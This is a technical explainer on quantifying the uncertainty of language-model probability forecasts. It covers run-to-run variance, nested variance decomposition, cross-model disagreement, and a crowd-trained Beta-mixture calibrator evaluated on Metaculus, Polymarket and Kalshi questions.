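Varying the evidence shows how much a model doesn't know only if the evidence bears on the answer. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave models summaries of human forecasters' comments on 202 Metaculus questions. The models' accuracy did not improve significantly, whether they received some of this material or all of it. If their forecasts varied little across different selections of such summaries, that would be weak evidence of how much the models were missing.

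### When the spread narrows

In each run, BLF keeps a running summary, called a "belief state", of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. On questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, keeping this summary cut the average standard deviation across runs from 9.4 points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 10.5 to 3.2 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation rose slightly.

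A smaller variance does not necessarily mean that a model is less ignorant. The summary could help it find and remember relevant facts, or just make every run settle on the same number. The scores suggest that the summary did more than reduce noise. On the same questions, the Brier score of the five-run mean fell from about 0.045 to 0.025 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 with Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. Random variation adds σ²/5 to the expected score of a five-run mean. Even if the original 9.4 points of variation between runs came entirely from a few questions with the widest possible swings, this would add only about 0.01, or half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement. The rest must have come from a smaller error shared by the runs.

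The prompts also included the current market or crowd forecast. Repeating that forecast would have scored about 0.034, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than that without the summary. The summary may have kept runs close to that forecast, which would narrow the spread and improve the score without giving the model any new information about the event. It may also have led to better search queries, but the study could not isolate that effect.

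### Splitting the variance by source

A nested design shows how much the model, the prompt and the run each contribute to the variation in forecasts. The researcher chooses several models, writes several prompts for each and runs every prompt several times. Each forecast is then the overall mean plus separate deviations for the model, the prompt and the run.

| Model | Prompt | Runs | Prompt mean | Model mean |
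|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.64, 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| A | 2 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.44, 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Start with the runs. The two forecasts in each row differ by 0.04, which gives a sample variance of 0.0008.

Next, the two prompt means for each model differ by 0.08, which gives a sample variance of 0.0032. Some of this is run noise, because the mean of two runs has a variance of 0.0008/2 = 0.0004. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 0.0028 between prompts.

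Finally, the three model means have a sample variance of 0.04. Prompts and runs contribute 0.0032/2 = 0.0016 of this, leaving 0.0384 for models.

The total variance is 0.0008 + 0.0028 + 0.0384 = 0.042. Models account for 91% of it, prompts for 7% and runs for 2%. Someone who used only model A and prompt 1 would have measured a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, but the standard deviation across all three sources is about 20.

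The split also shows where extra forecasts would help. With M models, P prompts per model and R runs per prompt, the variance of the overall mean is

V_model / M + V_prompt / (MP) + V_run / (MPR)

For the twelve forecasts in the table, this is 0.0133. Doubling the number of models halves it, while doubling the runs per prompt barely changes it, although both require the same number of forecasts.

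An estimate of V_model from only three models is as imprecise as a variance estimated from three runs, so the split for a single question is only a rough guide. The split also depends on which models the researcher picked. If each run does its own search, the run term also includes variance from differences in evidence. To measure that variance separately, the researcher can save several sets of search results and make several runs on each, which adds another level to the design.

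Collodel used a two-level version to check how many runs the central-bank study needed. For each of 293 press conferences, the model simulated the 30 traders ten times, giving ten measurements of disagreement. The reliability of an average over R runs is

G(R) = V_between / (V_between + V_within / R)

V_between is the variance of the ten-run averages across conferences, and V_within is the average variance between runs for the same conference. The closer the ratio is to 1, the more of the measured difference between conferences is real rather than noise. The ratio for a single run was between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on which interest rate the traders forecast, and the ratio for ten runs averaged 0.75.

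The ratio of 0.75 is somewhat too high because the ten-run averages are still noisy, which inflates V_between by about V_within/10. Subtracting that amount, as in the nested example, lowers the ratio to about 0.67. Even a ratio of 1 would mean only that a new set of runs would give the same result.

### When every run gives the same wrong answer

If a model repeats the same wrong answer, its sampling variance is zero and gives no warning when one would be most valuable. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement with other models can reveal such errors. They used five open models from different developers, each with 7–9 billion parameters, on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation.

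They measured a model's consistency with itself by comparing the meanings of ten of its answers. To include the other models without using more answers, they took two from each of the five models and measured how far the first model's answers differed from the whole set. They then estimated epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the model's disagreement with itself from this second measure. They label the disagreement with itself "aleatoric", but it is the equivalent of sampling variance for written answers.

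They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Adding cross-model disagreement raised the average AUROC on all ten datasets. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining several documents. In a separate test on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most self-consistent, other models disagreed significantly more with wrong answers than with right ones.

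The method worked best on questions with one correct answer and less well on summaries, which can differ between models without any of them being wrong.

For forecasts, squared differences between probabilities can replace differences in meaning. Suppose two models have mean forecasts m₁ and m₂ and the same run-to-run variance σ². On average, the squared difference is 2σ² between two runs of the same model and 2σ² + (m₁ − m₂)² between runs of different models. The excess is (m₁ − m₂)², which depends only on the difference between the models' mean forecasts. If one model always forecasts 80% and another always forecasts 40%, both have a run-to-run variance of zero, but the excess is 0.16.

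False memories are one plausible reason for a model to be consistently wrong. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall how 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 had turned out. For each later question that a model forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and counted how many the model had remembered correctly, wrongly or not at all.

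Forecasts were worst where the model had misremembered similar events, which seemed to do more harm than not recalling them at all. Each misremembered event among the ten was associated with a Brier score about 0.020 higher, compared with 0.007 higher for each event the model did not recall. Both figures are relative to events for which the model recalled the right outcome but got some details wrong.

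The study was observational, so a third factor, such as sparse training data on a topic, could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. Bhaskara and colleagues also asked each question only once, so they could not tell whether a false memory would recur in every run. One stored in the model's parameters probably would, and a second model would reveal it only if that model did not have the same false memory.

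### Errors that models share

Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose N forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts then reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that run the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

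The errors of models from different companies can be just as closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions using only the title and background. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

These correlations exaggerate how much ignorance the models share, because both studies measure errors against outcomes. The difference between a forecast and an outcome Y has two parts:

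forecast − Y = (forecast − p*) + (p* − Y)

The second part of the error is chance, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening and two forecasters miss that figure independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Chance contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the forecaster's own mistakes add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their own mistakes are unrelated.

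Spiro's other results show that the models did share errors. All three overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores averaged 0.175, and the published scores, biases and correlations imply that the mean of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150. Metaculus's human community scored 0.084. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts (dividing by N, the number of forecasts). Differences between the models therefore account for only about 0.025 of the 0.09 gap between the models' average score and the community's.

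At least 0.065 of the gap was error the models shared, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed it. Much of this error probably came from missing information, because the models had only a description of the question while the human forecasters could follow the news. A researcher would have had to give the models more evidence to reveal it.

When models have the same evidence, some still improve a combined forecast more than others. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination took two forecasts from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0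 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 point, because another model could replace it. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. The study reports no confidence intervals, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Schneider and Schramm found a similar pattern when they let models read each other's forecasts and reasoning. Groups combining GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered their logarithmic loss by about 4%, although the gain was statistically significant only when all three had the same information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

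Disagreement between models can also be misleading. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which make averaging useful, from mere spread in the forecasts. A poor model widens the spread without adding knowledge, and so does a model that learned the outcome in training when the others did not. Among the 15 models in that study, the advantage of frontier models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. On older questions, some of the apparent disagreement about the future may therefore have come from differences in which models' training data contained the answer.

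### Uncertainty in the parameters

Varying the model's parameters comes closest to sampling from the Bayesian posterior distribution. In the classic method, the deep ensemble (2017), researchers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting values and use the variance of the predictions as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The predictions tend to differ where the training data allow several solutions. Training five copies is practical for a small image classifier, but rarely for a large language model.

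Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, derive a shortcut that needs only one trained model. Let p(θ) be the probability that the model assigns when its parameters are θ, and let θ* be the trained values. For parameters close to θ*,

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

where the gradient g lists how quickly the probability changes as each parameter changes. The variance of p is then gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, Σ is far too large to compute in full, and even a simplified estimate needs the training data, which companies rarely release. The shortcut is to assume that all the parameters are equally uncertain and uncorrelated, so that

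Var(p) ≈ σ² (g₁² + g₂² + …)

With two parameters and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the variance is 0.25σ². Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model, the same calculation developers use in training.

On small problems where a good reference value could be computed, the rank correlation between the shortcut and the reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On questions for language models, the shortcut's estimate predicted errors poorly, with an average AUROC across four models of 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions. Combining it with p(1−p), the paper's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, raised the AUROC to 0.61 and 0.63. Asking a model to judge its own answer did better than this combination on trivia (0.69) but worse on misconceptions (0.55). The near-chance result on trivia suggests that a model can give a wrong answer even when small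 changes to its parameters would hardly affect that answer.

The method cannot split a forecast's total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because σ² is unknown and differs between models. We can use the sum of squared gradients to rank one model's answers by uncertainty, but not to determine whether the epistemic part of a 60% forecast is 0.01 or 0.1. The method also estimates the aleatoric part as p(1−p) at the mean forecast, which is actually the total variance and so includes the epistemic part.

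Another difficulty is choosing which probability to differentiate. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same estimate step by step to written solutions of maths and logic problems, where the relevant probability is that of the next token or the final answer. When a model writes "60%" as a forecast, the software can readily supply the probability of writing those characters. The gradient of that probability shows how easily the model might have written another number, but it does not measure the variance of the event's probability. To measure that variance, the model would need to compute the event's probability as a separate quantity.

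## Training a model to output a distribution over the probability

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator (BBC), which Dai and colleagues introduced in May 2026, takes the text of a question and another model's forecast, such as 60%, and outputs a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of that distribution is a corrected forecast. Its variance, called the model-based variance, estimates epistemic uncertainty without repeated runs.

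### Evidential deep learning

Networks that output distributions over probabilities are older than BBC. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, built one for classifying images. For each class, it outputs a nonnegative amount of "evidence", where an ordinary classifier would output a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If there are K classes and the parameters sum to S, the network's uncertainty is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence.

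For a yes-or-no event, this uncertainty is 2/5, or 0.4, for Beta(3, 2) and 0.04 for Beta(30, 20).

In the binary case, the main part of the training loss is proportional to (Y − m)² + v, where Y is the outcome and m and v are the mean and variance of the distribution. Another term penalizes evidence for the wrong class. To test the method, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at slightly larger angles. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

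*probly* (2026) still describes evidential deep learning as directly predicting a second-order distribution and treats K/S as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. K/S depends only on the amount of evidence, whereas variance also depends on the mean. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(4, 1) both have a K/S of 0.4, but their variances are 0.04 and 0.027. Researchers dispute whether either number measures epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, concluded that evidential methods can work well on practical tasks even though they quantify uncertainty poorly.

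BBC differs from an evidential classifier in its input and its training signal. An evidential classifier makes its own prediction from raw data, such as the pixels of an image, whereas BBC starts from a forecast that a larger model has already reasoned its way to. It needs only the text of that forecast, so it can be used with models whose internals are private. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) converts a finished model into an evidential one with a small add-on, but the add-on needs the model's raw output scores and internal state.

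BBC changes the training signal by learning from the spread of human forecasts as well as from outcomes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) similarly trained one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matched both the average prediction of an ensemble of models and the diversity of its members' predictions. BBC uses a human crowd in place of the ensemble.

### From a question to a distribution

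The process begins with the input model, whose forecast needs correcting. Dai and colleagues used seven input models at a temperature of zero. The prompt contained the question, the resolution criteria, the current date and the closing date, but no news articles, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. It also required a number, and a model that couldn't answer had to give the base rate.

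The calibrator then receives a short text with the question and the initial forecast. The first part of the calibrator is Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. It computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. The calibrator uses the hidden state at the last token as a summary of the whole input, because the model has processed all of the text by then.

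A small two-layer network turns this summary into the parameters of a mixture of five Beta distributions, which are five pairs of α and β and five weights that sum to 1. Drawing a value of p from the mixture means picking one of the five Betas according to the weights and then drawing from that Beta. The small network is trained from scratch, while the language model is adjusted through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. All of this runs on a single graphics processor.

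Dai and colleagues require every α and β to be greater than 1, to prevent extreme predictions. This also limits how wide each component can be. Wang (2026), in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*, proves that if no parameter is below 1, a distribution with an extreme mean must be narrow. In the binary case, a mean of 5% requires α + β to be at least 20, which limits the standard deviation to about 5 percentage points. A single Beta with this constraint therefore can't represent the belief that an event is probably very unlikely but might well be likely. A mixture can, by giving most of the weight to a component near 0 and the rest to one much higher.

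### The variance of a mixture

Suppose component k has weight w_k, mean m_k and variance v_k. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the component means:

m = w₁m₁ + … + w₅m₅

The variance follows from the average of p². Within component k, the average of p² is v_k + m_k², so across the mixture it is the weighted average of these. Subtracting m² gives

v = [w₁v₁ + … + w₅v₅] + [w₁(m₁ − m)² + … + w₅(m₅ − m)²]

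The first bracket is the average spread within the components, and the second is the spread between their means. This is the law of total variance again, with the choice of component in place of p.

Take a mixture of just two components, Beta(2, 8) with a weight of 1/3 and Beta(8, 2) with a weight of 2/3. Their means are 0.2 and 0.8, so the mixture's mean is 0.6. Each has a variance of 16/1,100, or 0.0145, which is therefore also the average within components. The spread between them is

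1/3 × (0.2 − 0.6)² + 2/3 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.0533 + 0.0267 = 0.08

The total is 0.0945, or 39% of the outcome's variance of 0.24. A single Beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and both parameters above 1 could not reach that total, because its variance is always below 0.069.

The same curve can be written as different mixtures, so the components don't necessarily represent scenarios or camps of forecasters who disagree, and the variance between them doesn't reliably measure disagreement. Only the total variance describes the belief. For example, Beta(3, 2) is exactly equal to a mixture of Beta(4, 2) with a weight of 0.6 and Beta(3, 3) with a weight of 0.4. The total variance is 0.04 either way. When the curve is written as one component, all of that variance is within the component, but when it is written as two, 0.0067 is between the components and 0.0333 is within them.

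### Whose uncertainty it is

The variance that BBC outputs is the calibrator's uncertainty about the event, not the forecasting model's. The calibrator receives only the question and one number, so for the same question it outputs the same variance whether Claude gives 60% in all ten of ten runs or gives 60% in a run that could as easily have ended at 20%.

The same limit applies to research, which can change the calibrator's variance only by changing the input model's forecast. Suppose the input model spends an hour searching the web for information about a merger, confirms several facts it had only guessed at, and still forecasts 60%. Its epistemic uncertainty has fallen, but the calibrator's variance is unchanged. The variance is best understood as a prediction of how widely a crowd's forecasts would range on a similarly worded question, given that the input model said 60%.

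Dai and colleagues tried adding the input model's written reasoning, which might reveal doubts and gaps, to the calibrator's input. Accuracy hardly changed. The Brier score went from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama-3.3-70B. The test scored only the mean forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning would have improved the variance.

### The questions and the crowd

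The data consist of 11,355 resolved binary questions, 4,229 from Metaculus and 7,126 from Polymarket. More than half are about politics. Dai and colleagues split the questions by date so that the calibrator could not learn from events in the period it would be tested on.

| Set | Questions resolved | Metaculus | Polymarket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Before April 2025 | 3,264 | 4,560 | 7,824 |
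| Validation | April to July 2025 | 545 | 1,372 | 1,917 |
| Test | August 2025 to January 2026 | 420 | 1,194 | 1,614 |

The test questions all resolved after the input models' training data ended. The Polymarket test questions were also better known than the Polymarket training questions. A market needed at least 100 recorded prices to enter the test set but only five to enter the training set.

Each question comes with a crowd histogram, which shows how human forecasts divide among probability bins. People on Metaculus state probabilities directly, and the site supplies a histogram with 100 bins, one for each percentage point. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's headline forecast is the median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones and bots left out by default. A Metaculus histogram therefore shows how much people disagree, though some of the disagreement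 may be because they last looked at the question on different days.

Polymarket has no such record of individual opinions. Its users buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens, and the site displays a single price at any moment. According to Polymarket, this price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, or the last traded price if those offers are more than 10 cents apart. With offers at $0.34 and $0.40, the site displays a probability of 37%. Dai and colleagues replaced the missing histogram with one made by collecting a market's prices from soon after it opened until it closed and sorting them into bins.

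A histogram of a market's prices over time can differ greatly from a histogram of its traders' opinions. Suppose the price is 30% for the first twenty days of a month, then a court ruling moves it to 90% for the last ten. The price histogram has a mean of 50%, though the price was never 50%, and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, even if all the traders agreed every day. If the price instead stays at 60% all month, the histogram is a single spike, even if half the traders believe 30% and the other half 90%.

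Movement over time is reasonable to measure, and it is close to what Bob meant in the dialogue about the presidential election, when he gave a range for where his forecast might go as evidence came in. But it is different from disagreement, and the calibrator is trained on histograms of both kinds without labels to distinguish them, so its variance mixes the two.

### What the training rewards

Training minimises the sum of two penalties. One is the negative logarithm of the probability that the mixture's mean assigns to the actual outcome. For a mean of 60%, this penalty is 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't.

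The other penalty compares the whole distribution with the crowd histogram, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution matches another. It grows when many crowd forecasts fall where the calibrator puts little probability. For example, if a bin holds 20% of the crowd's forecasts and the calibrator gives it 5%, that bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05), or about 0.28, to the penalty. Bins where the calibrator puts more probability than the crowd reduce the penalty, but the total can't fall below zero.

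The outcome penalty depends only on the mean, so information about width has to come from the histograms. The histograms are nearly sufficient for the mean as well. When Dai and colleagues removed the outcome penalty, Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score was 0.125, compared with 0.126 for both penalties together in the same set of trials. Crowd forecasts are good training targets here because the crowds were much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions compared with the language models' average of 0.196.

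### Accuracy and calibration

A natural rival to BBC is Platt scaling, an older correction that passes every forecast through one S-shaped curve. It has only two adjustable numbers, which Dai and colleagues fitted on the validation questions. The curve can learn that a model is overconfident and pull its forecasts toward the middle, or lower them all because most events don't happen. But it never looks at the question, so two forecasts of 60% always receive the same correction. These are the Brier scores on the 1,614 test questions:

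| Input model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | BBC trained on outcomes only | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

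BBC had the best score for every input model. For Claude Sonnet 4, it lowered the Brier score by 0.021, but Platt scaling, which fits two parameters and uses no language model, lowered it by 0.017.

Of the test events, 83% resolved No, so someone who knew this in advance and answered 17% to every question would have scored 0.17 × 0.83, or about 0.141. Before correction, all seven models did worse than that. After correction with BBC, Claude Sonnet 4 did about 11% better than the constant forecast, and the other models did between 3% and 6% better. The crowd scored 0.061, which is 57% better than the constant forecast.

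That human baseline probably overstates the crowd's skill a little. It is the score of the mean crowd forecast, and if Polymarket's mean covers the same prices as the histogram, it includes some from the market's last days, when the answer may have been in the news. The language models had no access to news. Even so, the gap between 0.125 and 0.061 is too large to attribute to timing alone without further evidence, and it shows how much available information about these events the calibrated forecasts missed.

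The advantage over Platt scaling, between 0.004 and 0.014, is harder to judge. Dai and colleagues averaged the five best training runs for each input model, and scores typically varied by 0.001 to 0.004 between those runs. They don't report how much the scores would change with a different sample of questions. BBC's win with all seven models is weaker evidence than seven independent wins would be, because the comparisons use the same questions and the same crowd.

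The change in ranking is clearer evidence that BBC added something. Across pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecast was higher for the event that happened in 72.3% of cases. Platt scaling can't change this figure because it adjusts forecasts along a rising curve, which keeps them in the same order. BBC raised it to 74.2%, compared with 95.8% for the crowd.

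BBC also reduced Claude's calibration error from about 10 percentage points to 2.7, while Platt scaling reduced it to 3.4. The crowd's calibration error was 5.5 points, so by this measure BBC was better calibrated than the people it learned from, even though its Brier score was twice theirs. The constant forecast of 17% would have had a calibration error of zero.

### Where the accuracy comes from

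When Dai and colleagues removed the initial forecast and gave the calibrator only the question, its Brier score was 0.140, almost the same as the constant forecast's. But it still ranked an event that happened above one that didn't 65.0% of the time, about as often as Llama-3.3-70B, a model seventy times its size. Presumably it had learned which kinds of question tend to resolve Yes.

Adding Claude's forecast improved the score from 0.140 to 0.126, while adding Llama-3.3-70B's improved it only to 0.136. The six open models' scores in the table also converge, from between 0.157 and 0.185 before correction to between 0.133 and 0.137 after it. When the input model is weak, then, the calibrator could get most of the final accuracy from the question alone, and the input forecast adds little.

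Using a single Beta instead of five raised the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.129 for Claude and from 0.136 to 0.145 for Llama-3.3-70B, which is worse than the constant forecast. Using anywhere from three to ten components made little difference. A single Beta may do worse because α and β must exceed 1, which forces it to be narrow when its mean is near 5%. The calibrator can then match a wide crowd histogram only by moving the mean toward 50%, which makes the forecast worse. Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error is consistent with this explanation, since it was 9.6 points with one component and 6.0 with five.

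Replacing the 1-billion-parameter calibrator with an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family slightly improved the Brier score, lowering it by 0.002 for both input models. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model was worse by 0.002 to 0.003. The quality of the crowd data had a larger effect. Pulling the training crowd's forecasts halfway toward 50% raised the score for Claude to 0.157.

### Questions from another market

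Dai and colleagues also tested BBC on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that was not a source of training data. More than half of the questions were about finance, whereas politics dominates the main dataset. Many Kalshi events have several possible outcomes, each with its own market, so the researchers picked one outcome at random and asked whether it would occur.

| Method | Brier score, Qwen3-32B | Brier score, Qwen3-8B |
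|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.238 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| BBC | 0.228 | 0.235 |

Platt scaling was fitted to questions that mostly resolved No, and it made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse on Kalshi, raising their calibration error from 10 points to 15. BBC's error was 6 points. BBC takes the question as input, so it can adjust when the subject changes, although the study does not isolate the reason for its advantage. Accuracy was low for all the methods, and BBC's best result was only 9% better than always answering 50%. Dai and colleagues tested only the corrected forecasts on Kalshi. They did not report whether the variance remained informative there, where the calibrator had not been trained on the crowd's forecasts.

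### Stronger input models

All seven input models date from 2025 or earlier, and they forecast without searching for news. Today's best systems do search and are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, so an overconfidence correction learned from Claude Sonnet 4 may improve them little. The closest evidence comes from Future-as-a-label-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained for forecasting. It was the most accurate model in the study before any correction, with a score of 0.137. BBC lowered that to 0.132, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve without using the question's text, lowered it to 0.134.

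## Why outcomes alone cannot teach the width of that distribution

BBC learns from human forecasts how wide its distributions should be. It could not have learned this from outcomes, because each question resolves only once, and the score from a single outcome depends only on the distribution's mean.

### One outcome scores only the mean

Suppose a calibrator outputs Beta(α, β) for a question. The probability that this distribution gives to a Yes is the average of p, weighted by the density:

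P(Y = 1) = ∫ p × p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α+1, β) / B(α, β) = α / (α + β)

Here B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The same steps give β / (α + β) for a No. Multiplying α and β by the same number leaves both probabilities unchanged, so Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) always incur the same logarithmic loss. For any distribution over p, including BBC's mixtures, the probability of a Yes is the mean, so any two distributions with the same mean incur the same loss.

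Adding more questions does not help a model learn the width of the distribution when each draw of p has only one outcome. A million questions whose probabilities follow Beta(3, 2) produce about 60% Yes, and so do a million whose probabilities follow Beta(30, 20). Dai and colleagues suggest that, in theory, infinitely many samples would identify the true α and β under this loss, but identifying them would require several outcomes for each draw of p and a loss that scores those outcomes jointly.

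Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 30,000 artificial questions. Each question was a set of ten numbers, and a fixed function of those numbers assigned it to one of three known distributions. For each question, they drew a probability from its distribution and a single outcome, then simulated a human crowd by drawing 1,000 forecasts from the same distribution. They then trained a small network to output α and β. The table adds the standard deviation of each distribution in percentage points.

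| True distribution | Learned from outcomes only | Learned from outcomes and simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 10), 5 points | Beta(1.4, 0.4), 25 points | Beta(44.8, 9.1), 5 points |
| Beta(5, 5), 15 points | Beta(0.6, 0.8), 32 points | Beta(4.5, 5.0), 15 points |
| Beta(10, 50), 5 points | Beta(0.2, 1.2), 23 points | Beta(6.7, 33.5), 6 points |

When the network was trained only on outcomes, the means of its distributions were within about 7 points of the truth, but the distributions were two to five times too wide. The loss doesn't favour wide distributions, so the excess width probably came from the network's starting values and the length of training. The simulated forecasts corrected the widths because they were drawn from the distribution that the network had to learn. The experiment therefore shows that outcomes alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that forecasts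 from real crowds would be, because nobody knows whether those are also drawn from that distribution.

On the real test questions, adding human forecasts to the training data brought BBC's distributions closer to the crowd histograms. With Llama-3.3-70B as the input model, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence fell from 11.6 to 9.5. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell only from 9.0 to 8.8, which is less than the variation between training runs. All these values are large, which suggests that on at least some questions the crowd's forecasts fell where BBC had put almost no probability.

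### Other loss functions

Sensoy and colleagues train their evidential network on the squared error averaged over its whole distribution, so the loss depends on the variance v as well as the mean. But v only adds to the loss. Whatever the outcome, Beta(3, 2) incurs 0.04 more loss than a forecast of exactly 0.6, so minimising this loss pushes the network towards complete certainty about its forecast.

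Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for a loss of this kind, using the example of a learner that is given repeated tosses of one coin and reports a distribution over the coin's chance of heads. First, the reported uncertainty should, on average, never rise as tosses accumulate, and it should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited tosses, the distribution should converge to the true chance. They proved that averaged losses such as the one above fail, because the report with the lowest loss always puts all its probability on a single value, even after a handful of tosses.

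The usual remedy is an extra penalty for departing from the flat distribution. If the penalty's weight is too small, the best report is still a single point, and if it is too large, the report never converges to the truth. The proofs don't rule out a range of weights in between, but a simulation by Bengs and colleagues shows why no fixed weight works. They measured width by entropy over 1,000 bins, which is 0 bits for a single point and about 10 bits for the flat distribution. For comparison, the last row gives the approximate entropy for someone who starts with a flat distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule.

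| Weight of the penalty | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Coin with a 5% chance, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Bayes' rule | 9.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A weight of 0.5 gives about the right width for the fair coin, but the other coin needs a weight of about 0.1. The right weight therefore depends on the coin's chance of heads, which the learner is trying to find out.

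Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any loss could do for second-order distributions what the Brier score does for probabilities, which is to make the honest report the only best one. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes distribution Q but may report some other distribution R, and the loss L(R, Y) depends on the report and one outcome. If Q has mean m, the forecaster's expected loss is

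m × L(R, 1) + (1 − m) × L(R, 0)

Only the mean of Q enters this formula, so someone who believes Beta(3, 2) expects the same loss from every possible report as someone who believes Beta(30, 20). The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make each person's honest report uniquely best. A loss that scores only the mean can still ensure that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, but every other distribution with the same mean will have the same expected loss.

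The argument assumes that the loss is computed from a single outcome and that only the loss determines the width. Bayesian inference does not make the second assumption. A prior sets the initial width and the data narrow it, as the coloured balls did in the urn example. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, which means the reported width always depends partly on the choice of prior.

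### A test against retrained networks

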